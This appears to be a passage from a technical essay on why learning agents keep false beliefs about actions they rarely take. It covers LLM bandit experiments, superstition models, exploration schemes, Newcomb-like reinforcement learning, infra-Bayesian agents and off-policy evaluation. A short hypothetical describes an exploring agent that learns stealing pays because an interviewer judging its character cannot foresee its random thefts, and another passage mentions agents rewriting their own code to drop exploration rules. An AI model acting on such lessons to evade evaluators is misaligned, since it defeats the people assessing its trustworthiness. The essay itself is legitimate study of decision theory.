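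A learner's initial beliefs can also come from words. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) offered language models three options that paid exactly 75, 50 and 25 points, and in some runs labeled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest". They scored each model by its loss, from 0 for always taking the best option to 1 for always taking the worst. On a task of choosing fields to farm, Qwen3-32B scored 0.03 with correct labels and 0.71 with swapped ones. On a task of recommending clothes, swapping the labels raised OLMo-3.1-32B's loss from 0.00 to 1.00, so it took the worst option practically every time. On the same task, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's loss rose only from 0.15 to 0.22. A standard exploration algorithm that can't read labels scored 0.15.

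The models explored much more when every payoff was negative. An observer could therefore get some of them to abandon a bad choice by making all the payoffs negative, even though a negative payoff doesn't indicate whether another option is better.

Training can make such lock-in more or less common. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained on slot-machine problems permanently abandoned the best arm more often than the untrained model. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), training raised by 13% the share of available actions that a small model tried. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds choosing which of two partners to give work to. They typically committed to one within the first few rounds, often the worse one.

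### Superstitions and how long they last

Economists have studied the same problem among people who learn from one another's reactions. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each person does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. But they may be wrong about what would happen if the person acted differently. A Nash equilibrium requires them to be right about that too.

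Levine gives an example from economic policy in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* A government wrongly believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, and it cares more about unemployment than inflation. It keeps inflation high, sees low unemployment, and never finds out that low inflation would have been harmless.

The book also estimates how much such errors cost. In experiments with a $10 ultimatum game, players lost an average of about $0.99 a game compared with the best they could have done. About $0.63 of this came from proposers asking for too much or too little. Proposers see only the response to the offer they make, so they could lose this money without knowing it. The experimenters can calculate the loss because they see the responses to many proposers' different offers. Pooling these responses can reveal the value of an action that a particular person never takes, but not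 what that person believed about it.

Some of these errors should be easier to discover than others. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which false beliefs can survive among people who are patient and willing to experiment. Their example is the second law of the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law code, which required an accused man to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law seems to be based on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

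In the model, a suspect first decides whether to commit a crime. If there is a crime, an accuser names either the real culprit or an innocent person they would like to harm. The river drowns the guilty and the innocent at the same rate, but the accuser believes that the innocent always survive. For illustration, suppose the drowning rate is 80%, punishment has a payoff of −10, and a crime or a successful false accusation has a payoff of 3.

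| Accuser's choice | Payoff the accuser expects | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Name the culprit | −2 | −2 |
| Name an innocent person | −7 | 1 |

The accuser names the culprit because of the false belief. A suspect who commits a crime then gets 3 − 8 = −5 on average, so suspects stay honest. Their belief about accusers is correct, and nobody has a reason to test the river.

Fudenberg and Levine compare this with a simpler superstition, that lightning strikes criminals dead. If people believed it, it would deter crime just as well, without needing accusers. But a patient young person has a good reason to commit one crime and see what happens. If no lightning comes, they can profit from that knowledge for the rest of their life. Enough people would try it for the belief to collapse.

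The false belief about lightning is one step off the path of normal behavior, because a single departure from it (committing a crime) is enough to test the belief. The belief about the river is two steps off, because someone must commit a crime and then an accuser must lie. When crime is rare, an accuser seldom gets the chance, and whatever they learn may be of no use for years. With the numbers above, suppose an accuser thinks there is a 20% chance that lying is as safe as telling the truth. They expect to lose 3.4 by lying once. If lying is safe, they gain 3 on each later occasion, so the expected gain per occasion is 0.6. Even if one lie showed for certain whether lying is safe, they would need to expect at least six more accusations to make it worthwhile.

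*Superstition and Rational Learning* proves that beliefs like the one about the river can survive, for suitable starting beliefs, however patient people are. The proof covers simple games in which nobody moves more than once. The result also depends on who makes the accusations, because criminals, if they are the accusers, have frequent chances to lie and more reason to experiment. The historical evidence is thin, since it rests largely on one ancient law. Beliefs that take two departures to test are the most likely to be false, but they are also hard for an observer to identify, because an accuser who fears the river behaves exactly like one who is simply honest.

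### The sunrise ritual

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines a similar resting point for a single agent that is unsure what causes what. The agent assigns a probability to each of several causal models. It chooses the action with the highest value, counting both the immediate payoff and the later gain it expects from the information. A *steady state* is a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is the best one given the beliefs, and its results leave the beliefs unchanged.

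In the main example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. They value the ritual at 9 and skipping it at 0. Both their model and the true one predict that the sun will rise after the ritual, so they learn nothing when it does. Skipping the ritual once would expose the error. But because they are certain of their model, they expect that skipping it would bring a day without sun and no new information.

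The paper contrasts this with a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People start to breed cobras for the money, many snakes escape, and the payoff is −5. No model the governor had considered can explain this, so he revises his beliefs and withdraws the bounty. He was as certain as the tribe, but he discovered his mistake because his false belief was about the action he took, whereas the tribe's is about one it doesn't take.

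Halpern and colleagues show that the agent always reaches a steady state if there is no randomness and the true model is among those it can fall back on. With randomness, it may never settle. Suppose an agent believes that one of two levers pays 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay 50%. Whichever lever it pulls for a while pays too rarely to be the 75% lever, so the agent becomes convinced that the other one is. It switches, and the same thing happens with that lever. Here the false belief is visible in the agent's behavior, because it never stops switching between two equally good levers.

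### Forcing the agent to try everything

All these agents would learn the truth if something made them take the other action. Under *epsilon-exploration*, an agent takes every action with some small probability ε, however bad the action looks. Suppose the greedy learner that gave up on B after one failure now also pulls B in a random 1% of rounds. It will next pull B after about 100 rounds on average. That pull has a 70% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the learner's estimate rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and it starts choosing B again. If the learner later gives up on B again, random exploration will eventually make it retry. In the long run its estimate approaches 0.7, although it learns slowly while it rarely pulls B.

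Exploration also helps the observer, who now sees B's outcomes and how the learner responds to them. Suppose two learners both estimate B at 1/3, one after a single failure and the other after 99 successes and 199 failures. An observer can't tell them apart while they pull only A, but after one more success on B, the first learner goes back to B while the second barely changes its estimate.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Suppose the learner pulled B in every hundredth round. It could come to believe that B gives a high reward in rounds 100, 200 and 300 and none in the rest. Its data would never contradict this, since it pulls B only in the exploration rounds. To correct the belief, it would have to treat those rounds as samples of the ordinary ones, and it has no reason to do that if it can tell them apart. To ensure that exploration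 is unpredictable, they suggest that the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

The amount of exploration matters too, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains using an agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor. A logical inductor runs a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the agent's own program. Simple programs called traders bet on the statements, and those that bet badly lose money. Suppose a rich trader bets that if the agent takes the ten, it will get nothing. The bet lowers the estimate for the ten, so the agent takes the five. Because the agent didn't take the ten, the market cancels the bet, and the trader keeps its money for the next round. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen sketches a scheme that rewards traders for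 their predictions about the action the agent took, but expects it to have the same problem.

The trader loses money whenever exploration makes the agent take the ten. *Density Zero Exploration* examines how often the agent has to explore. If it explores in round n with probability 1/2ⁿ, the probabilities add up to only 1, and a rich enough trader can afford the losses. A fixed probability of exploring would bankrupt the trader, but the agent would keep making deliberate mistakes at the same rate forever. A probability of 1/n seems to solve both problems, because it shrinks to zero while its sum grows without limit.

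But the trader could then interfere only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the probabilities again add up to 1. If those were the important rounds, the agent would get them wrong every time. The solution is to assign a share of exploration to every pattern of rounds that a trader could feasibly pick out. In the kth round of a pattern, the agent explores with probability at least p/k, where p is the pattern's weight and all the weights add up to 1. The trader then runs out of money whichever rounds it chooses, and the overall rate of exploration still goes to zero.

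Deliberate exploration gives better estimates for rarely taken actions than accidents do. In the cosmic-ray case, the agent would turn right only if radiation damaged its circuits, so its estimate for turning right would describe a damaged agent. If the chance of damage is one in a billion and the agent also turns right in a random 1% of cases with its circuits intact, only about one right turn in ten million comes from damage, and the estimate describes a working agent. *Musings on Exploration* adds that estimates for very unlikely actions are fragile in any case. Computing one means dividing by the probability of the action, which magnifies small errors in the other numbers.

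### The security guard

Even frequent, unpredictable exploration can teach an agent the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an epsilon-explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer would spot a settled habit of stealing, but can't foresee a random theft, or may forgive it as a one-off. Random thefts can therefore wrongly teach the agent that a habit of stealing wouldn't keep it from being hired.

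Suppose the job is worth 10 and stealing adds 3. An honest guard that steals only when exploring gets 13 when it steals and 10 when it doesn't, so it correctly learns that stealing yields more. If it then becomes a thief, nobody hires it and it gets nothing. Occasional honesty won't get it hired either, because the interviewer can't predict when it will be honest, just as the interviewer couldn't predict the random thefts. The guard therefore never learns from its new experience that honesty was the better policy.

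The agent knows accurately what happens if it steals unexpectedly, but it needs to know what happens if it is the kind of agent that steals. Newcomb's problem has the same structure when the predictor can't foresee exploration. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,000,000 when it does so. When it explores by taking both, it gets $1,001,000, so it learns to take both. From then on it usually gets $1,000, and when it explores by taking one box, it gets nothing.

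An evidential agent takes one box because its choice is evidence of what was predicted, but a choice made through random exploration provides no such evidence. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an evidential agent that explores and, for this reason, learns to give up a large reward that it would get for being predicted to take the five. So an observer who sees an exploring agent take both boxes can't conclude that it follows causal decision theory. Whether learning must end this way depends on which policies are stable in the long run.

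### Exploring early

The trouble in these cases is that the agent's exploration surprises the predictor as well as the agent. *Predictable Exploration* looks for a way to surprise only the agent. A logical inductor's estimates improve the longer it runs. Suppose the agent makes its decision, including the decision whether to explore, using the estimates from an early stage. At that stage it can't foresee its own exploration. A predictor that has run for longer can, and it fills the boxes accordingly. The results of exploring are then quite different, as this table shows for a predictor that is right about everything it can foresee:

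| Usual choice | Usual result | Result of an unforeseen switch | Result of a foreseen switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

With foreseen switches, experience favors one box whichever policy the agent starts from.

Early exploration is meant for the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. If the agent uses all its power, it can work out the prediction before it chooses. The prediction then looks like a fixed fact, and taking both boxes looks better. An agent that decides early chooses while the predictor can still out-think it.

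An agent that decides early also has worse information, so *Predictable Exploration* suggests that it first choose a policy for responding to whatever it works out later, then apply that policy. This two-stage approach also helps in games against other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, an agent that predictably cooperates encourages the other player to betray it. The agent does better to explore rules such as "cooperate slightly more often than I expect the other player to." A shrewd opponent might still refuse to cooperate until the agent adopted a more generous rule.

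It is also unclear when the early stage should occur, since it must come late enough to choose well but early enough for the predictor to foresee its choice. The proposal also doesn't give the later stage good action counterfactuals of its own. By then the agent can work out what it chose earlier, so to ask what would happen if it did something else, it must again suppose something it knows to be false.

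### Is exploration a hack?

Some researchers think an agent shouldn't need random mistakes to choose well. They object to exploring in a one-off decision merely so that the estimates for the other actions are well defined. A person choosing between a five and a ten, for example, doesn't need to have taken the five at random. Few of these researchers object to exploration in a problem like the two slot machines, where the agent will face the same choice many times and can use what it learns.

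*Musings on Exploration* argues against forced exploration on practical grounds. Some actions can't be undone, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits, and an agent that explores forever will eventually take all of them. An agent able to rewrite itself would probably remove a rule that made it do such things. The post favors agents that, like AIXI, explore only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. It acknowledges that such an agent can get stuck if its initial beliefs are bad enough, and suggests that the agent let a human choose whenever it suspects a trap.

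The replies to the post defend exploration on several grounds. One is that calculating exactly when information is worth gathering can take far too much computation, whereas simple randomized methods are fast. Another is that an agent able to rewrite itself might see that exploration helps its reasoning and decide to keep it.

*Musings on Exploration* rejects one popular argument against exploration, the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts out with a low opinion of crossing will cross only when it explores, so the bridge explodes every time. Its experience then supports its false belief, and an observer who recorded the crossings would make the same mistake. The post considers the problem unfair because it attacks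 the ability to run experiments, on which any learner depends. This objection applies less easily to the security guard example, where the interviewer has an ordinary reason to care what sort of agent the applicant is and is not trying to punish experiments.

Another reply to the post is that most of the exploration need not happen in the agent's own lifetime. An agent with a huge brain can simulate a slightly smaller agent that faces the same two bills, and learn from that agent's exploration. Few individual agents would then have to take a dangerous action. The author answers that the standard design still makes each agent explore forever, so this alone would not reduce the danger. If a design did move the exploration into simulations, an observer would see only an agent that takes the ten every time, and couldn't tell from its behavior whether its belief about the five came from thousands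 of simulated trials or from none.

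## Can we tell why a trained agent takes only one box?

An agent that always takes one box in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem may be an evidential reasoner. It may also have a wrong estimate of what it would get from taking both boxes and never test it, or it may rely on a model of the predictor supplied by its designers. An observer can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what a learner can settle on when its environment responds to its policy as well as its actions.

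### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) calls such an environment a *Newcomblike decision process*. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, what happens next depends on the current situation and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, it can also depend directly on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

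Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose a car in a trial picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. The added safety on careful days probably makes up for the longer trips. But once all such cars drive carefully and people know it, other drivers cut them off and refuse to give way. Trips then get much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial couldn't show this effect because other drivers didn't know when the car would be careful.

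For Newcomb's problem, Bell and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 15 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability p. One box then pays 10p on average, and two boxes pay 10p + 5. The average payoff of the whole policy is

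p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

For any fixed policy, taking two boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the agent's average payoff rises with p, its probability of taking one box, so the best policy is to take one box every time, which yields 10.

In most versions of the problem, the predictor instead predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, even when the action is chosen at random. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box gives an average reward of 9.9 and taking two gives 5.1, so a learner that tries each option often enough will take one box. They think a predictor that reads the policy is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know the probabilities it uses without knowing what it will randomly pick. An observer who sees one-boxing therefore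 has to ask which kind of predictor the agent faced in training.

### Strong and weak ratifiability

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate each action's value and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. For their main theorem, they assume that in the long run the learner almost always takes an action it rates highest, and that if its policy settles down, its estimates for *all* actions approach their true values under that policy. They prove that the learner can then settle only on a *strongly ratifiable* policy, in which every action the learner takes has the highest true value when the learner follows that policy.

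A learner with accurate estimates would notice any better action and move toward it. Taking two boxes pays 5 more than taking one under every policy, including always taking one box (15 against 10) and always taking two (5 against 0). Always taking two boxes is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy, and this kind of learner can't settle on always taking one box, even though that is the best policy.

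The strong assumption is that the estimates become accurate for every action. Bell and colleagues show that several standard algorithms satisfy it if they try every action infinitely often and adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and if the rewards change continuously with the policy.

A second theorem assumes accurate estimates only for actions that the learner takes infinitely often. Under this assumption, the learner can settle only on a *weakly ratifiable* policy, in which all the actions it still takes have the same true value. Untaken actions can have any value. A policy that always takes the same action is automatically weakly ratifiable, because it has only one action to consider. Without exploration, one-boxing and two-boxing therefore both meet the condition.

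A learner of this kind still cannot settle on a mixture of the two actions, so an observer can tell that an agent that has settled on taking one box 70% of the time is not such a learner. But if the agent always takes one box, the strong theorem rules out only a learner with an accurate estimate for taking two.

Both theorems apply only if the policy settles. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always takes its favorite action never follows that policy, so if it keeps exploring, its policy never settles.

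### From 10 down to 5

Suppose a learner expects 10 from taking one box and 9 from taking two, and never explores. It takes one box every time and earns 10. Its estimate of 9 is wrong whether it refers to taking two boxes once by surprise, which would earn 15, or to doing so habitually, which would earn 5.

Now suppose the learner takes the other option in a random 2% of rounds. It keeps its policy fixed for a long batch of rounds, averages the reward from each action during that batch, and then makes the action with the higher average its usual choice.

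| Usual choice | Average for one box | Average for two boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 9.8 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Two boxes | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

After the first batch, the agent compares 9.8 for one box with 14.8 for two and switches to two. After the next batch, it compares 0.2 with 5.2 and keeps taking both. If it then gradually stops exploring, its earnings approach 5. Exploration alone lowered its earnings by only 0.1 a round, but acting on the results lowered them by another 4.8.

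A learner that revises its estimates after every round can behave differently. Suppose it moves each estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff. Two surprise payoffs of 15 raise its estimate for two boxes from 9 to 9.6 and then to 10.14, which is more than one box ever pays, so it switches to two boxes. But the predictor now expects this, and the next round will probably pay 5, lowering the estimate to about 9.6. The estimate for one box is usually still close to 10, so the learner goes back to one box until exploration brings another surprise payoff of 15. It can repeat this cycle for a very long time, taking one box in well over 90% of rounds.

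The strong theorem doesn't exclude this, because the learner's policy never settles. Bell and colleagues also prove results about how often a learner takes each action in the long run when exploration becomes ever rarer. They show that any two actions that each keep a positive share of the rounds must yield the same reward when each is the agent's regular choice. Here one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 5, so if the shares settle, the agent must take one of the two actions in practically all rounds. Under their conditions, that action can be one-boxing, even if the learner keeps trying two boxes forever.

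Experience can also lead to one-boxing without exploration. Suppose a learner starts by expecting 9 from two boxes and 8 from one, and replaces each estimate with the latest payoff. It takes two boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and gets 5. It then takes one box, gets 10 and never takes two again. Its estimate of 5 for two boxes would be wrong if it took them unexpectedly, but right if it took them habitually and the predictor foresaw it. An evidential reasoner would use the same estimate.

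In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) argues more generally that an agent that does whatever earned high rewards in similar past problems ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends. Whether trial and error favors one box or two therefore depends partly on whether the predictor foresees the trials, which the interviewer failed to do with the security guard's random thefts. An observer who arrives after the early rounds can't see whether the predictor foresaw the agent's trials.

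### Three agents with the same record

Suppose an observer watches three agents play 1,000 rounds with the payoffs above. Each takes one box every time and gets 10.

One agent that takes only one box is the non-exploring learner that expects 9 from two boxes. Its estimate is false but not very pessimistic, far from the worst-outcome beliefs that can make any policy optimal. Another is an evidential reasoner that knows the rules, so it expects 10 from one box and 5 from two.

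The remaining agent is infra-Bayesian. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built one as a proof of concept. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision for agents that can't reasonably assign a probability to everything. It separates ordinary uncertainty, which an agent can average over, from *Knightian uncertainty*, where the agent has no basis for choosing probabilities. The agent holds a set of ways to evaluate a policy and uses the lowest result:

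value of a policy = minimum over the set of (λ × expected reward + b)

Each member of the set has its own probabilities, weight λ and constant b. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the value of those histories to b, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. If the set has only one member, taking the minimum over the set makes no difference and the agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian. In four slot-machine problems, Aryal and colleagues' agent matched a Bayesian agent exactly.

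In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or 0. The agent gets the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. It scores a range of policies, from never taking one box to always taking it, and picks the best. It takes one box if the accuracy is above 55% and two if it is below. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs and a perfect predictor, it would score a policy that takes one box with probability p at 5 + 5p, so it would always take one box.

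| Agent | Expects from one box | Expects from two boxes | Origin of the estimate for two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-exploring learner | 10 | 9 | An initial guess it never tested |
| Evidential reasoner | 10 | 5 | Its own choice as evidence of the prediction |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | 10 | 5 | A model of the predictor from its designers |

Aryal and colleagues argue that their infra-Bayesian agent takes one box for the correct reason, whereas an evidential agent takes one box without representing the causal structure accurately. The agents' choices alone can't show this difference in their experiment. With their payoffs and a predictor of accuracy α, an evidential agent expects 10α from one box and 10(1 − α) + 1 from two. These are equal at α = 55%, exactly where the infra-Bayesian agent switches. Because the designers told the agent how the predictor works, its success is not evidence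 that it could have learned this by playing.

### When a causal agent takes one box

One-boxing rules out causal reasoning only if the observer knows that the agent believes the prediction is already fixed.

An agent might instead believe that the predictor works by simulating it, and that it could be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what follows with the standard amounts. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. With a probability of one half for each, one box is better by

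0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With the usual Newcomb payoffs, a probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough to justify taking only one box, provided the simulated agent cares about the real agent's winnings. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, taking one box gains 10 if the agent is the simulation and loses 5 if it is real, so the probability has to be above one third.

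The observer would also need to know how the agent assigns this probability. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, then either simulates the agent or fills the box at random. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being in the simulation. Suppose the opaque box holds 10 when full and the transparent box holds 4. A causal agent that assigns 1/3 expects to gain 3.3 and lose 2.7 by taking one box, so it takes one. A causal agent that assigns 1/4 expects to gain 2.5 and lose 3, so it takes two. Both agents use the same decision theory and agree on how the predictor works, so their choices differ only because they assign different probabilities to being in the simulation.

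A causal agent may also take one box for more ordinary reasons. If the predictor relies on the agent's past choices, taking one box today makes the opaque box more likely to be full tomorrow, and a far-sighted agent may consider that worth the immediate loss. The agent may also have bound itself in advance. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes two boxes. A causal agent buys the contract if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, and from then on taking one box is better whatever the opaque box holds. An evidential agent doesn't buy it because it expects to take one box anyway. An observer would need to see the contract decision as well as the choice of boxes to tell these two agents apart.

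### Tests that would separate the three agents

An observer who can intervene has several ways to tell the non-exploring learner, the evidential reasoner and the infra-Bayesian agent apart. This table gives the expected results with Bell and colleagues' payoffs:

| Test | Non-exploring learner | Evidential reasoner | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent take two boxes when the predictor expects one | Starts taking two | Keeps taking one | Keeps taking one |
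| Put 8 in the full opaque box instead of 10 | Tries two | Keeps taking one | Keeps taking one |
| Announce that the predictor will toss a coin | Takes one at first | Takes two | Takes two |
| Announce that the predictor's accuracy will vary between 60% and 95% | Takes one at first | Takes one if it expects more than 75% on average | Takes one half the time |

An agent forced to take two boxes gets 15, which raises the learner's estimate of what two boxes are worth. If the learner holds its estimate of 9 as firmly as if it came from n earlier trials, raising it above 10 takes more than n/5 forced rounds. The test assumes that the learner treats forced rounds like any others and that the evidential reasoner does not, because a forced choice, like a random one, is no evidence of the prediction. It also requires that the predictor not foresee the intervention. Otherwise the agent gets 5, and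 the learner becomes even less likely to take two boxes.

Lowering the amount in the full box to 8 changes the reward for the action the agent already takes. The learner's estimate for one box falls toward 8, below its estimate of 9 for two, so it tries two. The evidential reasoner and the infra-Bayesian agent expect only 5 from two boxes, so they keep taking one. This assumes the learner doesn't know that both options include the same opaque box, since otherwise it would lower both estimates together. The test measures the agent's estimate for two boxes but not how the agent reached it, so a learner that happens to expect 5 would be indistinguishable from an evidential reasoner in this test.

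The coin-toss announcement tests whether the agent's choice depends on its beliefs about the predictor. If the prediction is independent of the policy, taking two boxes is better by 5 under every rule considered here. The observer must look at the first choice after the announcement, because once the coin tosses begin, one box yields only 5 on average and the learner will also switch to two. The test assumes that the evidential reasoner understands and believes the announcement. For Aryal and colleagues' agent, someone would have to change the accuracy in its model by hand.

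Only the announcement about varying accuracy separates the evidential reasoner from the infra-Bayesian agent. In Aryal and colleagues' model, if an agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always taking one box averages as little as 6, at 60% accuracy, and always taking two averages as little as 5.5, at 95%. If the agent takes one box half the time, the predictor expects one box with probability 1/2 whatever its accuracy, and the agent always averages 7.5. An agent that maximizes its worst-case average therefore takes one box half the time. An evidential reasoner that expects an average accuracy of 77.5% compares 7.75 for one box with 7.25 for two, and always takes one. The test works only if the infra-Bayesian agent treats the accuracy range as Knightian uncertainty instead of averaging over it, and the observer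 sees enough rounds to recognize a mixture.

The kitten problem is another way to tell these two agents apart. The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten, while an agent that scores policies would pet it, as long as, in its model, infection with the parasite doesn't depend on the policy. But the evidential agent may also pet the kitten if it has already noticed its own fondness for cats, because petting then gives it no further evidence of infection.

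The observer could also let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. Everitt and colleagues' evidential agent avoids looking, because it knows it will take both boxes once it has seen the contents. People who take one box do not all reason this way. Evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes if both are transparent, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed that their reasoning would still favor taking one. Aryal and colleagues' agent can't yet take this test, because it handles only problems in which nothing happens before the choice.

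### Avoiding an action out of caution

So far, each agent has avoided taking both boxes because it expects that to pay less. An infra-Bayesian agent can also avoid an action without having one definite expectation of what it pays. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, arm 1 of a slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities every round. The agent always pulls arm 2 because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4, while arm 1 guarantees only 0.3. It would continue even if arm 1 did better for a long time. A Bayesian agent that considers all the allowed probabilities equally likely also starts with arm 2, but it does so because it expects arm 2 to pay more.

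Aryal and colleagues then add a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. Both agents assign probabilities to which arm pays more. The Bayesian agent also assigns a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats that as Knightian uncertainty.

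They measured regret, which is how much less an agent earns on average than the best policy would if it knew the true world. These are the median totals for agents that always pull the arm they rate highest:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.60 |
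| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.60 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.40 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms only the Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, which hit the catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the other two agents. The Bayesian that gave a risky world 99% probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, so an observer can't tell the two apart from their results. But they avoid the trapped arm for different reasons. The figures imply that each pull in a risky world has a 1% chance of catastrophe, which makes the arm worth −9.3 there and 0.7 in a safe world. The Bayesian weights these values by their probabilities and gets about −9.2. The infra-Bayesian agent acts on the lower value without judging how likely either world is.

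The difference appears when most worlds are safe. Each pull of the worse arm then adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.60 means 99 such pulls, while the Bayesian that expects 1% makes only one. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the better arm because it has learned which arm gives a reward more often, and that arm is the one that might be trapped.

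## How much can data say about an action that is rarely or never taken?

An observer who wants to know whether an agent is right to avoid an action, but can't take the action themselves, has to estimate its value from a record of what the agent did and the rewards it received. This is off-policy evaluation, estimating how one policy would perform using data gathered under another. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the example of an advertiser that sees whether a user clicked on the ads it showed, but learns nothing about the ads it didn't show.

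### Reweighting the record

Suppose an agent chooses at random, taking A in 98% of rounds and B in 2%, and the observer wants to know the value of always taking B. The average reward over all rounds mostly reflects A. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each round a weight:

estimate = (1/n) × sum over rounds of [π(a) / π_D(a)] × r

Here n is the number of rounds, a is the action in a given round and r is its reward. π_D(a) is the probability that the observed agent takes a, and π(a) is the probability under the policy the observer wants to evaluate. For the policy "always take B", each round with A has weight 0 and each round with B has weight 1/0.02, or 50.

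The estimate is correct on average because the weights adjust for how often the observed agent takes each action. The agent takes action a with probability π_D(a), and each occurrence is weighted by π(a)/π_D(a). Multiplying the two gives π(a), the probability that the new policy would take the action. This requires overlap, meaning that wherever the new policy might take an action, the observed agent must have a positive probability of taking it too (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

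An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in any one case. Suppose the record has 10,000 rounds and B pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.5. If the agent takes B with probability p, the variance formula that Dudík and colleagues derive gives

standard error = √[(0.5/p − 0.25) / 10,000]

| How often the agent takes B | Expected rounds with B | Weight of each | Standard error |
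|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| 2% | 200 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 0.02% | 2 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Never | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

When B is taken in 2% of rounds, the observer can roughly estimate its average reward. At 0.02%, the estimate is useless. Each success with B adds 0.5 to it, so it has a 37% chance of being 0 and an 8% chance of being 1.5 or more, even though the reward can't exceed 1. Averaging the rewards from the rounds with B works somewhat better, with a standard error of about 0.035 at 2%, but at 0.02% there are only about two rewards to average, so the observer still learns very little.

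These figures describe B's true value, not what the agent believes about B. To infer the agent's estimate from the same 200 rounds, the observer would also need to know the agent's starting beliefs and how it updates them.

The weights become much larger when a policy makes several choices in a row, because the weights for each choice are multiplied together. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a world that never changes, where the agent picks one of two actions at random. To evaluate a policy that takes action B 20 times in a row, importance sampling needs sequences in which the agent took B all 20 times, and only about one in a million qualifies. Yet a few hundred single rounds would be enough to estimate B's reward. Methods that use single rounds in this way need far less data, but they assume that the description of each situation includes everything that affects what happens next.

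### Filling gaps with a model

The observer can avoid reweighting by fitting a model that predicts the reward for each action and using its predictions for B. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. Its estimates usually vary less from one dataset to another than those from importance sampling, but they will be wrong if the model is wrong.

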